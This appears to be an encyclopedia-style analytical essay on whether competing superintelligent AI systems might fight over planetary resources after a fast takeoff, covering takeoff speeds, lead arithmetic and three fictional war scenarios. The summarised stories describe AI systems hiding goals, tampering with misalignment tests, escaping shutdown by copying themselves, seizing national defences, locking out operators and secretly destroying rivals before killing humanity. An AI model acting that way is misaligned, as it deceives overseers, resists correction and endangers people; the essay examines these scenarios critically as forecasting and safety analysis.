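# Competing superintelligent systems and the case for a conflict over planetary resources after a fast takeoff

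## The scenario and the terms it uses

A war between superintelligent systems over the Earth's resources is a hypothetical outcome of very rapid progress in artificial intelligence (AI). A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In the scenario, two or more of them appear at nearly the same time, some perhaps working for rival companies or states and some already beyond anyone's control. Each has goals that require energy, matter and computing power, and each can see that the others might destroy it. They fight because the first to attack may win outright and any of them could break a promise not to attack. They use weapons they have just designed, and humans are too slow to protect themselves. Humans could be harmed without being the target, and the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, describe humanity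 as a possible "civilian casualty" of fighting between AI systems.

The case has no canonical text. Its parts come from several authors, some of whom stop well short of the whole. As a list of premises it runs like this:

1. Several systems reach superintelligence close together. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a story from a forecasting group, two companies trail the leader by one month.
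2. Their goals need the same finite resources. Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that a very wide range of goals gives a system reason to gather more of them.
3. Striking first pays. On Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's account, the first system strong enough to attack has reason to hit every potential rival as soon as it can.
4. No deal holds. Political scientists call this a commitment problem: a bargain fails because one side will later have both the power and a reason to break it.
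5. Superintelligent systems can develop new weapons very quickly. AI that can stand in for human researchers would probably squeeze decades of technological development into years or months, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*.
6. Humans cannot answer in time. Bostrom's line on the fastest case, which a 2020 summary of *Superintelligence* quotes, is that "nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost".

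If the six premises were independent and each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance of all six being true would be about 26 per cent. They aren't independent, though, and one premise can make some of the others more likely and the rest less likely. A very rapid rise to superintelligence makes sudden new weapons and helpless humans more plausible, but it makes a near-tie less plausible, because a project that goes from human level to superintelligence in a week finishes before a rival one month behind reaches human level.

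### Superintelligence, polarity and advantage

Most definitions of superintelligence don't specify how much better than humans "far better" means. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) requires a system to outperform the best humans at almost every kind of mental work, by twice as much as the best humans outperform a median professional. If the median professional scores 50 at something and the best human scores 80, a superintelligence would have to score 140. Nobody has such scores for most of what people do, so the threshold mainly helps forecasters agree on what they are forecasting.

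A war might start before any system is superintelligent. A system that is superhuman at hacking and biology could do enormous damage while still being mediocre at other things. In the AI Futures Project's story, the rogue system, Agent-4, gathers weapons and threatens to use them while it is still some way short of superintelligence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model doesn't require the attacker to be superintelligent either.

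A unipolar outcome is a future in which one superintelligent system holds decisive power, and a multipolar outcome is one in which several do. Bostrom's older term for a unipolar world is "singleton", which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines more broadly as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. Both a democratic world republic and a dictatorship would qualify. "Unipolar" and "multipolar" describe the final state, so if five systems fight and only one survives, the outcome is unipolar. *Paths to singleton*, an essay that sorts arguments about the rise of AI by their assumptions, treats the change from many powers to one as irreversible, because a single power has the means and the incentive to stop any new rival from appearing.

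A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other means large enough to dominate the world. People disagree about whether the American atomic monopoly after 1945 was one. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a session of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant thought the United States could have won world domination by bombing Soviet cities with its first few weapons and building more while its enemy was off balance. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few more cities would not have crippled it. Grace added that a small group inside the American project would have struggled to seize that power for itself. The disagreement matters for the scenario because an attacker can overestimate its lead and end up in a long war instead of winning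 quickly.

A misaligned system pursues goals different from those its developers or humanity would want. Misalignment comes in degrees. In AXRP's episode *50* (2026), Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, described systems that at first take actions out of line with human goals, and later actively hold goals of their own and become adversaries.

Most of the scenario's premises don't require misaligned systems. Two systems that faithfully serve hostile governments could fight over the same power stations and chip factories. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists fear of being overtaken by rivals among the ways an AI-driven revolution could destabilise relations between states, and that fear can arise without a misaligned system. Misalignment makes the biggest difference to what happens to people, because a system that serves a government is at least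 supposed to protect some of them.

### What "fast" means

Takeoff is the rise of AI from roughly human level to superintelligence. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* sorts takeoffs by length, and *Superintelligence 6*, the reading group's notes on that chapter, gives the three classes. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Behind them is a simple equation:

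rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve with a given amount of effort. Early on, humans supply the effort, and it grows as fast as budgets and hiring allow. After what Bostrom calls the crossover, the system supplies most of the effort itself, so each gain helps produce the next.

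Whether this gives a takeoff of weeks or of decades depends on how the time per doubling changes. If capability doubles every six months, ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase, take five years. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all ten fit inside a year. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, too, a fast takeoff usually needs each doubling to take less time than the last.

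Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely. The reading group's notes dispute his argument and identify its most controversial step as the claim that growth before the crossover would be explosive or that the crossover would be near. They use Google to show why a crossover might be far off. If Google made its search engine 10 per cent faster, and its staff spent 0.5 per cent of their working hours searching, the company would save 0.05 per cent of its time, which would barely speed up the next improvement. The example is now dated because a system that writes a company's code does a far bigger share of the work than a search engine does, although how much faster the whole company then moves is a separate question.

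A bigger source of confusion is that "fast" has changed its meaning, and in recent writing it often means months. The AI Futures Project uses "fast takeoff" for less than a year between an Automated Coder, which can do all of a leading project's coding, and superintelligence. In December 2025 Lifland gave that a 30 per cent chance, and gave a takeoff of under three years 60 per cent. The group's mid-2026 revision somewhat lowered the probability of very fast takeoffs, because the model now includes the training needed to put software improvements to use. The meaning of "slow" has changed too. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, by economic value, to all of them, with significantly superhuman systems within another year. The essay's writer had previously called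 that kind of takeoff slow, though it is moderate on Bostrom's scale.

Some texts don't distinguish between the meanings. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper, uses "fast" or "hard" takeoff for a jump that could take months or even minutes. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein define takeoff as ending once a system is acting on its own and can mount an attack or a defence, which may happen before superintelligence. These differences matter a lot for the war scenario, because a one-month lead is enormous in a three-day takeoff but modest in a three-year one. A government might also be able to do quite a lot during an eleven-month takeoff, even if it could do nothing during one that lasted an afternoon.

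A system that thinks fast also won't necessarily develop weapons fast. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) points out that arguments for a fast takeoff tacitly assume both that intelligence gives a large advantage and that it does so quickly. In physical science, the advantage is largest when there are many wrong hypotheses to rule out, but ruling them out requires experiments, which take time however intelligent the system is.

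### Why unrelated goals lead to the same resources

The premise about resources rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will often have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones. Stephen Omohundro proposed a version of it in 2008 under the name "basic AI drives". Bostrom preferred to avoid the word "drive", which suggests an urge. People file their tax returns without feeling an urge to, because not filing would interfere with other things they care about.

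Bostrom starts from what he calls the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence might care only about calculating the digits of pi. We therefore can't infer its final goal from its intelligence, but we can guess at some of the means it would use. If its goal concerns the future, it can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, so it has a reason to survive. It also has a reason to keep its present goal, since a version of itself with another goal would stop calculating pi. It has a reason to seek more computing power, which would let it calculate more digits, and better technology, which would get more computing power out of the same matter and energy.

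A system with a modest-sounding goal may still have reason to keep using more resources. Bostrom considers a system whose only aim is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use further resources to check and recheck the count, as long as this didn't set back anything it cared about and it had nothing better to do. A system that cared only about one small region of space could still use the rest of the universe for computers and defences. Such a system would stop if using more resources set back something it cared about, or if its goal gave some weight to leaving things alone.

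Two AI systems can come into conflict without disagreeing about anything. For example, one that calculates pi and one that makes paperclips could compete for the same electricity.

Bostrom's strongest claims about unlimited resource acquisition, however, concern a superintelligence without serious rivals. He wrote that where a system can't rule out other powerful systems, strategic considerations complicate its reasons for acquiring resources "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend". Acquiring resources may not be worthwhile when an equally strong rival already holds them. The war scenario involves several powers, so it needs a version of the thesis that is harder to defend than the one for a single power.

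Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* examines the general thesis more closely, using decision theory to ask what follows if an agent's basic desires are picked at random. It finds some biases, including one towards choices that leave less to chance and another towards preserving the agent's own desires, which is in line with Bostrom. A bias across random desires is a weaker claim than a rule that nearly every agent follows, and much weaker than a prediction that any particular system will seize a power grid.

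### From one winner to several rivals

In 2005, Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. One route was a decisive breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology, which the leader could use to keep everyone else from catching up. A war between superintelligences would then be unlikely, because the leader would have secured control before a second superintelligence existed.

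His 2014 book also discussed worlds with many powers, but at less length. *Superintelligence 17*, the reading group's notes on those pages, names the economist Robin Hanson as perhaps the loudest proponent of the view that such worlds are more likely. The book's discussion of this multipolar future is mostly about economics. Cheap digital workers push human wages down towards the price of a machine, owners of capital become very rich, and populations may grow until resources run short. The discussion assumes strong protection of property rights, which a war over resources would end.

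Other writers added conflict to the scenario. *Paths to singleton* models a world where a stronger AI conquers a weaker one whenever the resources it expects to gain are worth more than the effort. The essay adds that a weaker system could beat a much stronger one if it specialised in conflict and the stronger one had devoted few resources to defence. Zweibelson (2023), writing in an American military journal, raised the possibility of war between those who already have an AI singleton and those trying to build one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model the timing of an attack, comparing how long it takes with how far the rival lags behind and how long the rival needs for a defence. They still judge that, on balance, several superintelligences would be safer for humanity than one. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 story, the rival systems arm themselves, come close to war, and then agree to divide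 up outer space.

At the end of 2026, several companies have models near the frontier, and AI agents do part of the research for the next ones. The AI Futures Project's mid-2026 update put China about seven months behind. In that update, Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI had doubled the speed of software engineers at the leading companies. Anthropic staff put the speed-up at about four times in an internal survey in April 2026.

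## Three written accounts of a war between AI systems

No two AI systems have ever fought a war, so the only concrete cases are stories. The AI Futures Project describes a near-war. A military theorist describes an American and a Chinese system that wreck each other in hours, and a pseudonymous essayist describes one system that destroys all the others without anyone noticing. A story can't show that a war is likely, but its author has to decide who attacks whom and why, which makes weak steps in the argument easier to spot.

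### A near-war that ends in a deal

Steven Veld wrote the AI Futures Project's story in January 2026. It is a variation on *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), in which one American company, OpenBrain, dominates the race to superintelligence. In one of *AI 2027*'s two endings, OpenBrain finds that its best system, Agent-4, is misaligned and shuts it down, and Agent-4 doesn't resist. In Veld's version, OpenBrain has close rivals and Agent-4 fights back. Veld also made alignment slightly easier, the American government somewhat more competent and AI persuasion more important.

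The story's dates stayed the same. Kokotajlo and colleagues had considered 2027 the single most likely year for superhuman AI, although their median estimates were somewhat later. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) gave about a 50 per cent chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028, which would make the story's events happen roughly a year later.

At the start of 2027, two American companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, trail OpenBrain by a month, and the Chinese company DeepCent trails it by more than six months. (All four are fictional.) Chinese hackers steal the weights of an OpenBrain system, the numbers that make up a trained model, and DeepCent turns them into its own system, Deep-1. The American companies rush products to market because none of them can risk falling behind. A NeuroMorph system removes a safety check from a hospital's medication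 software, and four intensive-care patients die. NeuroMorph then raises the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 4 to 9 per cent, while OpenBrain's share is 3 per cent. Elaris uses NeuroMorph's safety research to train Elara-3, which turns out to be trustworthy. Veld counts this as a benefit of having several companies at the frontier, since it makes it more likely that at least one will get alignment right, but admits being more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the group.

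Agent-4 appears in September. It far outperforms top human experts at hacking, biology and AI research, and it hides its long-term goals from OpenBrain. Because OpenBrain may well discover them, Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. Deep-1, which is also misaligned, decides to cooperate with the stolen copy. The two form a single organisation, which Veld compares to a corporate merger, with hundreds of thousands of copies of both spread through all of DeepCent's research. Neither can seize power alone, and each would probably end up powerless against the United States without the other. Agent-4's ideas improve Deep-1 so much that DeepCent renames it Deep-2.

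In October a whistleblower leaks an OpenBrain memo about Agent-4, and NeuroMorph and Elaris merge. The president orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to test each other for misalignment. The human experts find the results ambiguous, partly because Agent-4 has tampered with the evidence. They judge Agent-4 more likely than not to be misaligned, and the president orders OpenBrain to shut it down. DeepCent also freezes its copies of Agent-4, but by then Agent-4 has placed other copies on computers elsewhere.

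In November Agent-4 releases its own weights, so that any government with enough computers can run it. It tells leaders in several dozen countries that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance, and that countries without it will fall behind. Washington threatens sanctions but also offers to share 15 per cent of its AI computing power among countries that let American inspectors check their data centres for Agent-4. Many accept. More than a dozen refuse, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, and begin using Agent-4 for low-stakes tasks. As tensions rise, many of them put it in charge of targeting for drones and cruise missiles. Agent-4 also works with terrorist groups on biological weapons.

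Even with all this, Agent-4 and Deep-2 estimate their chance of taking over the world at only 10 per cent, and neither has broken into any country's nuclear command systems. Waiting would make their position worse, because the American government has moved most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris, where more than 300,000 automated researchers are improving Elara-3.

On 4 December, Iranian drones strike an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Russia and China warn that further American progress in AI could justify a nuclear response. Elara-3 advises the Americans to seek a deal, and they limit their response to destroying much of Iran's drone infrastructure. Agent-4 and Deep-2 needed a much bigger war to have a real chance, so they contact Elara-3 and negotiate. Deep-2 gets half of outer space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 gets a quarter on behalf of the United States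 and its allies. Elara-3 also gets Earth, which the other two care little about.

To enforce the deal, the three systems design a fourth, Consensus-1, which will run on most of the world's AI chips. Governments know it as the enforcer of an arms-control treaty, but only top American officials know that it will also enforce the division of space. Making enough chips that can run only Consensus-1 takes nearly a year. Meanwhile, governments switch off about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power, which throws the economy into disarray, but the treaty survives. In later decades, Agent-4 and Deep-2 leave for the stars, and the Chinese government falls after learning too late that Deep-2 had betrayed it. Humanity settles its quarter of space under an American-led world government.

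The terms look strange because Elara-3 settles for 25 per cent of space even though its side is stronger. If it had a 90 per cent chance of winning everything, fighting would bring it 90 per cent on average. Veld explains that Elara-3 is averse to the deaths a war would cause and prefers a small certain share to the risk of losing everything, while its opponents expect to become irrelevant anyway and so have little to lose. The peace therefore depends heavily on Elara-3's values, since a system that cared only about its expected share of space would probably have fought.

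Veld finds it plausible that the deal would collapse and that Agent-4 and Deep-2 would then attack, leading to a world war. Veld chose the peaceful branch largely because it was easier to model. Kokotajlo found the sequence of upheavals and a grand treaty "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", though he said such things happen quite often in his group's war games. He could also imagine the United States racing on and winning, or a third world war.

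A reader of the AI Futures Project's story raised a different objection, that Veld doesn't explain when AI systems begin to control resources directly. Companies own the computers at the start and pay for them with investors' money. Another reader answered that a system gains this control once it has enough military power on its side to stop others taking what it holds. Agent-4 has some of that power by December, but it still runs mostly in data centres that belong to governments, so the objection has some merit.

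The same group, the AI Futures Project, has since recommended a future with many more competitors. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) presents a plan, explicitly not a prediction, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan would let dozens of companies catch up with the frontier and would deliberately create "mutually assured compute destruction", a term that echoes nuclear deterrence. The group evidently doesn't think that having many near-equal competitors must lead to war, at least if governments have prepared for it.

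### Mutual destruction in hours

*Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson, 2026) begins with a much shorter conflict. Zweibelson directs an innovation group at US Space Command and published the article with Marine Corps University Press, but the views are his own. He uses "artificial general intelligence" to mean superintelligence, though the term often means roughly human-level AI.

In his story, OpenAI announces an early system of this kind in late 2026. China announces its own in 2027, after stealing and copying American work, and the American government takes control of OpenAI's system and others like it. The next few years bring enormous prosperity and preparations for war. The American system urges the country's leaders to give it access to all their defences, insisting that only it can stop a Chinese attack. On 27 May 2030 it takes full control of the defences. Within 12 hours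 the Chinese system calculates that the threat is almost certain and responds worldwide. The two systems destroy each other, and within hours nearly all advanced technology is unusable. Humans don't know which side won, and because they can't repair the technology, they return to seventeenth-century conditions.

The trigger is plausible. A system that takes over its country's defences to protect it looks to the other side very much like one that is about to attack. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, and it can start a war that neither side wanted.

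The ending is much less convincing. Zweibelson doesn't explain how a war between two AI systems would take away steam engines, bicycles and vaccination, which all came after the seventeenth century and don't need computers. He also writes that the war can't directly harm humans, but a real return to the technology of 1650 would starve most of humanity, because the world then supported roughly half a billion people, compared with more than eight billion today.

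Zweibelson uses the term "phantasmal war" for both a war that humans can't detect and a war on people's shared sense of what is real. His opening story is mostly about the first kind, and a second story, at the end of the article, is closer to the second kind. In that story, China moves against Taiwan in 2030, and almost overnight 80 per cent of Taiwanese people no longer want to resist. The other 20 per cent seem to be people who don't use certain social media or have little access to computers. Russia, which has fallen far behind in AI, detonates four nuclear weapons in orbit, and within days the world has no working satellites. The United States and its NATO allies announce an AI defence system in October, and a week later it locks out its human operators.

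In this second story, states start the fighting, which lasts months. The AI systems never fight each other, but people still suffer. Zweibelson wrote both stories to persuade military planners that their theories of war won't hold once superintelligence exists, and he doesn't assign a probability to either.

### A purge that nobody notices

"The Silent War", an essay that A. Nobody posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025, describes a war without even the brief exchange of attacks. One very advanced system discovers a rival and hides from it. It locates every copy and backup of the rival and waits until it is certain of destroying them all. The attack can then take seconds. Humans see only that a leading AI system has failed for no apparent reason, and its developers start over.

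The winner does the same to every later rival. Eventually it concludes that humans will always build another rival, so it gradually gains control of infrastructure and kills everybody. With no threats left, it switches itself off.

A. Nobody originally explained the first attack by arguing that a system might eliminate competitors because this is the safest way to go on pursuing its task. In a later version of the introduction, A. Nobody instead blames "AGI hunters", systems that people build specifically to destroy other AI systems. If a war requires such a hunter, governments could agree not to build one, and the case for a war starting by itself is weaker.

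A. Nobody accepts that AI systems could cooperate but argues that a single hunter would ruin it. Even if 99 per cent of systems preferred peace, all of them would have to attack first in case the remaining one attacked them. But the 99 per cent could join forces against the hunter. A. Nobody replies that the hunter must be the most advanced system of all, because otherwise it would fail at its purpose. That explains why its builders would want this, but it gives no reason to expect them to succeed.

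The essay lists several of its own weaknesses: backups might survive, humans might notice that AI projects keep collapsing, and some systems might find it better to coexist. A. Nobody concedes that even a much more advanced system probably couldn't eliminate a rival completely and would have to keep finding and suppressing surviving copies. That would make the purge a long campaign and give people many more chances to notice it. The attacker is also supposed to wait until it is certain, but it can't wait long in the race A. Nobody expects, where the first system to detect the other has an overwhelming advantage.

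A. Nobody suggests looking for advanced AI projects that fail irreversibly without an external cause, and for signs that somebody deliberately corrupted their data. Such signs would support the hypothesis, but their absence would be only weak evidence against it, because the attacker would supposedly disguise its work as an ordinary failure.

The final shutdown is also doubtful. In a conversation that A. Nobody appended to the essay, ChatGPT pointed out that a system could never prove it had no hidden rivals left, so the safest course might be to stay switched on for ever. Similarly, Bostrom's paperclip-maker has reason to keep counting its paperclips because it can never be certain it has made the right number. A. Nobody still thought shutdown more likely, but added that by then, whether the system shut down would make no difference to humanity.

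### How the accounts compare

| | AI Futures Project | Zweibelson, opening story | A. Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Three main ones, with copies of one in over a dozen countries | Two | Any number, until one is left |
| Duration | About a month of escalation, then a deal | Hours, after three years of rivalry | Seconds for each attack, plus an unknown time to prepare |
| Who starts it | Iran, while two AI systems push countries towards war | The Chinese system, after the American one takes over its country's defences | The first system able to destroy its rivals |
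| What they fight over | Survival and computing power, then outer space | Security | Security from present and future rivals |
| What becomes of humans | They keep Earth and a quarter of space | They survive with seventeenth-century technology | They die out |

None of the three accounts describes a war over the Earth's energy and matter. Veld assumes that Agent-4 and Deep-2 want vast resources (premise 2), but gives them so little interest in Earth that they can leave it to somebody else. Zweibelson and A. Nobody don't need that premise, because in their stories fear of a rival is enough to start a war. This makes a war easier to imagine, since the systems don't have to run short of anything first, but it doesn't support the claim that they would fight over the planet.

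All three accounts assume that capable rivals will exist at nearly the same time (premise 1). Veld argues for this briefly, on the grounds that several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026, but only assumes the one-month gap. In both Veld's story and Zweibelson's, China catches up by theft, which at least explains how a rival could close the gap. One system might dominate before any other appears, as A. Nobody acknowledges, and in that case there would be no real war between AI systems.

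A. Nobody argues that striking first is worthwhile (premise 3), but only if the attack can't fail. Zweibelson assumes premise 3 because Bostrom and others expect a superintelligence not to tolerate competition. Veld's Agent-4 and Deep-2 consider an all-out attack, but they put their chances at one in ten and prefer to bargain. Veld therefore rejects the premise that no deal can hold (premise 4), at least in the branch he follows. A. Nobody uses the lone hunter to argue for premise 4, and Zweibelson assumes it by never letting his two systems negotiate.

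Zweibelson does argue that new weapons would arrive very quickly (premise 5). He imagines an AI that can write one good doctoral dissertation in a month, then runs a thousand copies of it and uses the results to improve the AI itself. He concludes that this would produce a century of progress in a few years, but doesn't consider how long the experiments would take. The author A. Nobody assumes that the attacker will have whatever tools it needs. Veld hardly uses the premise, because Agent-4 relies mainly on drones, missiles and viruses, and even three cooperating AI systems need most of a year to manufacture their chips.

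Zweibelson and A. Nobody also assume that humans can't respond in time (premise 6). In Veld's story, by contrast, the American government shuts down Agent-4 at home, concentrates computing power in the company with the most trustworthy system and sends inspectors abroad, all within about two months. Veld adds that the technical checks behind the treaty work only because people had invested in them beforehand.

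## Whether several systems would reach superintelligence close together

All three stories require rivals of roughly equal strength. A fast takeoff makes this less likely, because a small lead matters more and one system is more likely to win before it has a rival.

In an example from Bostrom's 2014 book, the leading project is six months ahead of its rival. Each project takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover, where the system starts to drive its own progress, and three more to reach superintelligence. If the leader reaches human level in month 0, it has a superintelligence in month 12. Its rival reaches human level in month 6 and the crossover in month 15, three months after the leader has finished. If every stage took ten times as long and the lead were still six months, the rival would pass the crossover two years before the leader finished, and both systems would be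 improving themselves during those two years.

Katja Grace pointed out that in the first nine months, before the crossover, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. The rival may be able to use many of the same improvements, so a six-month lead could be much shorter by month 9.

### What a lead is worth

For two systems that double in capability at the same steady pace, the rule is:

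leader's advantage = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

The leader's advantage is how many times more capable it is than a rival at a given moment. If capability doubles every week, a one-month lead gives the leader time for just over four extra doublings, which makes it about 20 times as capable. If capability doubles every six months, the same lead allows only a sixth of a doubling, which makes the leader 1.12 times as capable.

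| Doubling time | One-month lead | Seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 20 times | Over a billion times |
| One month | 2 times | 128 times |
| 3.5 months | 1.22 times | 4 times |
| Six months | 1.12 times | 2.2 times |

China trailed by roughly seven months in the AI Futures Project's mid-2026 estimate. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, puts METR's doubling time for that length at about 3.5 months among recent models, compared with seven months in METR's original estimate. At the faster rate, a developer seven months behind has a model that can do one-hour tasks when the leader's can do four-hour tasks. That's a big commercial advantage, but it doesn't look like enough to take over the world.

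The figure of a billion is unrealistic, because growth would almost certainly hit some limit before a system doubled thirty times in seven months. But doubling times may also shrink during a takeoff, in which case the same lead in months produces a wider and wider gap in capability. In the earlier example, where the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, a one-month lead makes the leader only 1.12 times as capable at first. When the leader finishes its tenth doubling, near the end of month 12, the rival is still partway through its fourth, and the leader is about 80 times as capable.

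The leader is still only a month ahead, though, and the rival will reach the same point a month later unless somebody stops it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that takeoff takes equally long for every system, so two systems that start a month apart finish a month apart, whether takeoff lasts a week or ten years. The length of takeoff therefore makes no difference in their model. Under this assumption, a faster takeoff helps the leader only if it lets the leader do more damage in that month.

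### Whether a lead lasts

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, AI Impacts, 2019) argues that one project might come to dominate even in a fairly gradual takeoff. Kokotajlo imagined something like the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed, and gave at least a 30 per cent chance that a single project would gain the ability to take over the world. Leads of about four months to three years are fairly common in technology, and he thought such a lead could last through a takeoff of a few years.

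He retracted the argument in 2021, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. He compares two projects to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The same is true of the projects if each keeps all its discoveries secret. If the leader makes only a tenth of its new discoveries itself and the rest are available to everybody, its lead in time shrinks, as the gap in seconds would if a strong wind were pushing both cars along.

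For example, a leader with 100 secret ideas is two years ahead of a rival that learns 50 ideas a year. If faster public research lets the rival learn 500 a year while the leader still has only 100 secrets, the lead falls to about ten weeks. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century. He made an exception for a company that does a large share of the research itself, and guessed that 30 per cent of the strategically relevant work would probably be enough.

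Companies are keeping some of their methods secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's team found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". In Kokotajlo's model, secrecy like this preserves a company's lead, measured in time, but doesn't lengthen it.

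To pull away, the leader has to go through several doublings before its rivals reach the same stage, so the doubling time must be much shorter than the lead. Some older arguments relied on doubling times of hours or even seconds, based on the assumption that an AI would think at about the clock speed of a processor, billions of steps a second. Today's models produce at most a few thousand tokens (short pieces of text) a second, and developers commonly need three to six months to train a successor. At that pace, a six-month lead is long enough to train one or two successors, but a one-month lead is too short to train any.

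Each round may also bring less than the last. Training already works this way, because each further improvement of the same size in a model's predictions requires multiplying the resources again. Suppose the first round of self-improvement doubles capability, and each later round brings 70 per cent as many doublings as the one before. The total then never exceeds three and a third doublings, or about a tenfold gain, and the rival eventually reaches that level too. If each round brings more than the last, there is no such ceiling. Wu's student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), adds that a leader who hits a bottleneck gives the others time to catch up. Hardware is a likely bottleneck, because new chip factories and power stations take months or years to build even if a superintelligence designs them.

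A system that gets far ahead in intelligence still has to use that lead to gain control over its rivals before they finish their own takeoffs. Breaking into their computers might be quick enough, but winning elections or buying up most of the world's chips would probably take longer than the few months available in a close race. The rivals could also join forces, and they would have strong reason to, since a system that could beat any one of them might lose to several at once.

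But not every improvement requires a new training run. An AI can rewrite the tools and software around it in days, and future systems may learn on the job as people do. Wu also accepts Bostrom's point that an AI project could grow without the conflicting interests and slow communication that hold back large human organisations. And a small early lead would keep growing, even without a decisive breakthrough, if the leader could use its extra chips and money to get more of both. I'd put more weight on training times than on any of these arguments while a new model still takes months to train, but that could change during the takeoff.

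### Other routes to many systems

A rival could also catch up by stealing a model. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay on superintelligence and national security, argued that China had a clear path to being competitive unless American companies drastically improved their security. Stealing a finished model reduces the lag to the time it takes to copy the files and get them running. A thief with fewer chips would then start falling behind again, so theft is most useful shortly before the critical period.

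Wu argues that competitors can also learn without theft, since they can often work out what the leader is doing from published science and leaks. In Wu's account, Bostrom replies that a rival that sees a better approach still needs time to switch to it, perhaps nearly as much as it would need to start from scratch. Wu answers that rivals can follow approaches of their own, and that the leader can't disable a secret project it doesn't know about. Secret projects would be most common if a small team could build a superintelligence from a few simple principles. That looks unlikely while frontier models need months of training on huge numbers of chips.

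Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect lags to shorten as the number of serious projects grows. If each project reaches superintelligence at a random moment within the same year, the average gap between the first and second is four months with two projects and one month with eleven.

One developer can also have several systems at once. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, noticed that two unreleased versions on the chart of Anthropic models in METR's assessment share dates with public ones, and takes them to be different stages of the same underlying models. The gaps between the versions are 1.6 to 1.7 points on Anthropic's capability index, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate of 29 points a year. Systems this close in capability already exist, but they may not be rivals. Exact copies of a model presumably share its goals and have little to fight over. Versions with different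 later training could have different goals, though nobody knows how different the training would have to be for them to fight.

Safety policy might also narrow the gaps. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's response, includes the company's own loss curve and discusses the drawbacks of using loss as a limit. Under Pachocki's proposal, a developer would stop at each limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to continue. If the leader has to wait at a limit, the others can catch up, so a policy meant to prevent an uncontrolled takeoff would also make a near-tie more likely.

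### How far apart the developers are

The leading public models are very close in capability. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested both models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and neither met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

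Their predecessors were close too. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports scores on Epoch's index of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. At 29 points a year, a two-point gap is less than four weeks of progress, and at half that rate it is about seven weeks. This conversion is rough because the 29-point rate comes from Anthropic's internal version of the index. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that both models scored 65 per cent on Epoch's work tasks.

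Which company leads depends on the subject. In Lee's breakdown, GPT-6 Astra was ahead overall and set a record in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 beat it at software engineering by 167 to 164. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark that includes cybersecurity, biology and chip design, but described it as bad at software engineering. Two systems could therefore have the same overall score while one was better at improving itself and the other at attacking.

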